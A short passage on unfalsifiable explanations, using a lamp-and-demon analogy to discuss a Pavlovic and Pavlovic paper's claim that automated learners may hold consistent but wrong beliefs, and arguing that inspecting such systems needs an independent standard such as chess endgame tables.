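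Suppose a lamp lights up on every third press of a button. One explanation is that a mechanism counts the presses. Another is that a demon sleeps through two presses and wakes at the third. The second explanation predicts every flash, and its claims about the demon stay consistent from one press to the next. If we can't open the lamp, pressing the button will never give us evidence against the demon. As Pavlovic and Pavlovic say of theories in general, such an explanation "may be consistent but wrong".

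They suggest that chatbots and other automated learners are likely to end up with beliefs like these. Their paper gives little support for this. It proves that unfalsifiable explanations exist, but not that training would find them, and they say they have tested their constructions only on toy examples. The existence of such explanations still matters to an inspector, because a system that believed one would account for every observation, make correct predictions and have consistent beliefs, whether or not it was right about what it can't observe. To check that, we need a standard that the system's beliefs can't influence. The chess table is one, because a network's verdict on a position doesn't affect whether White can force mate.
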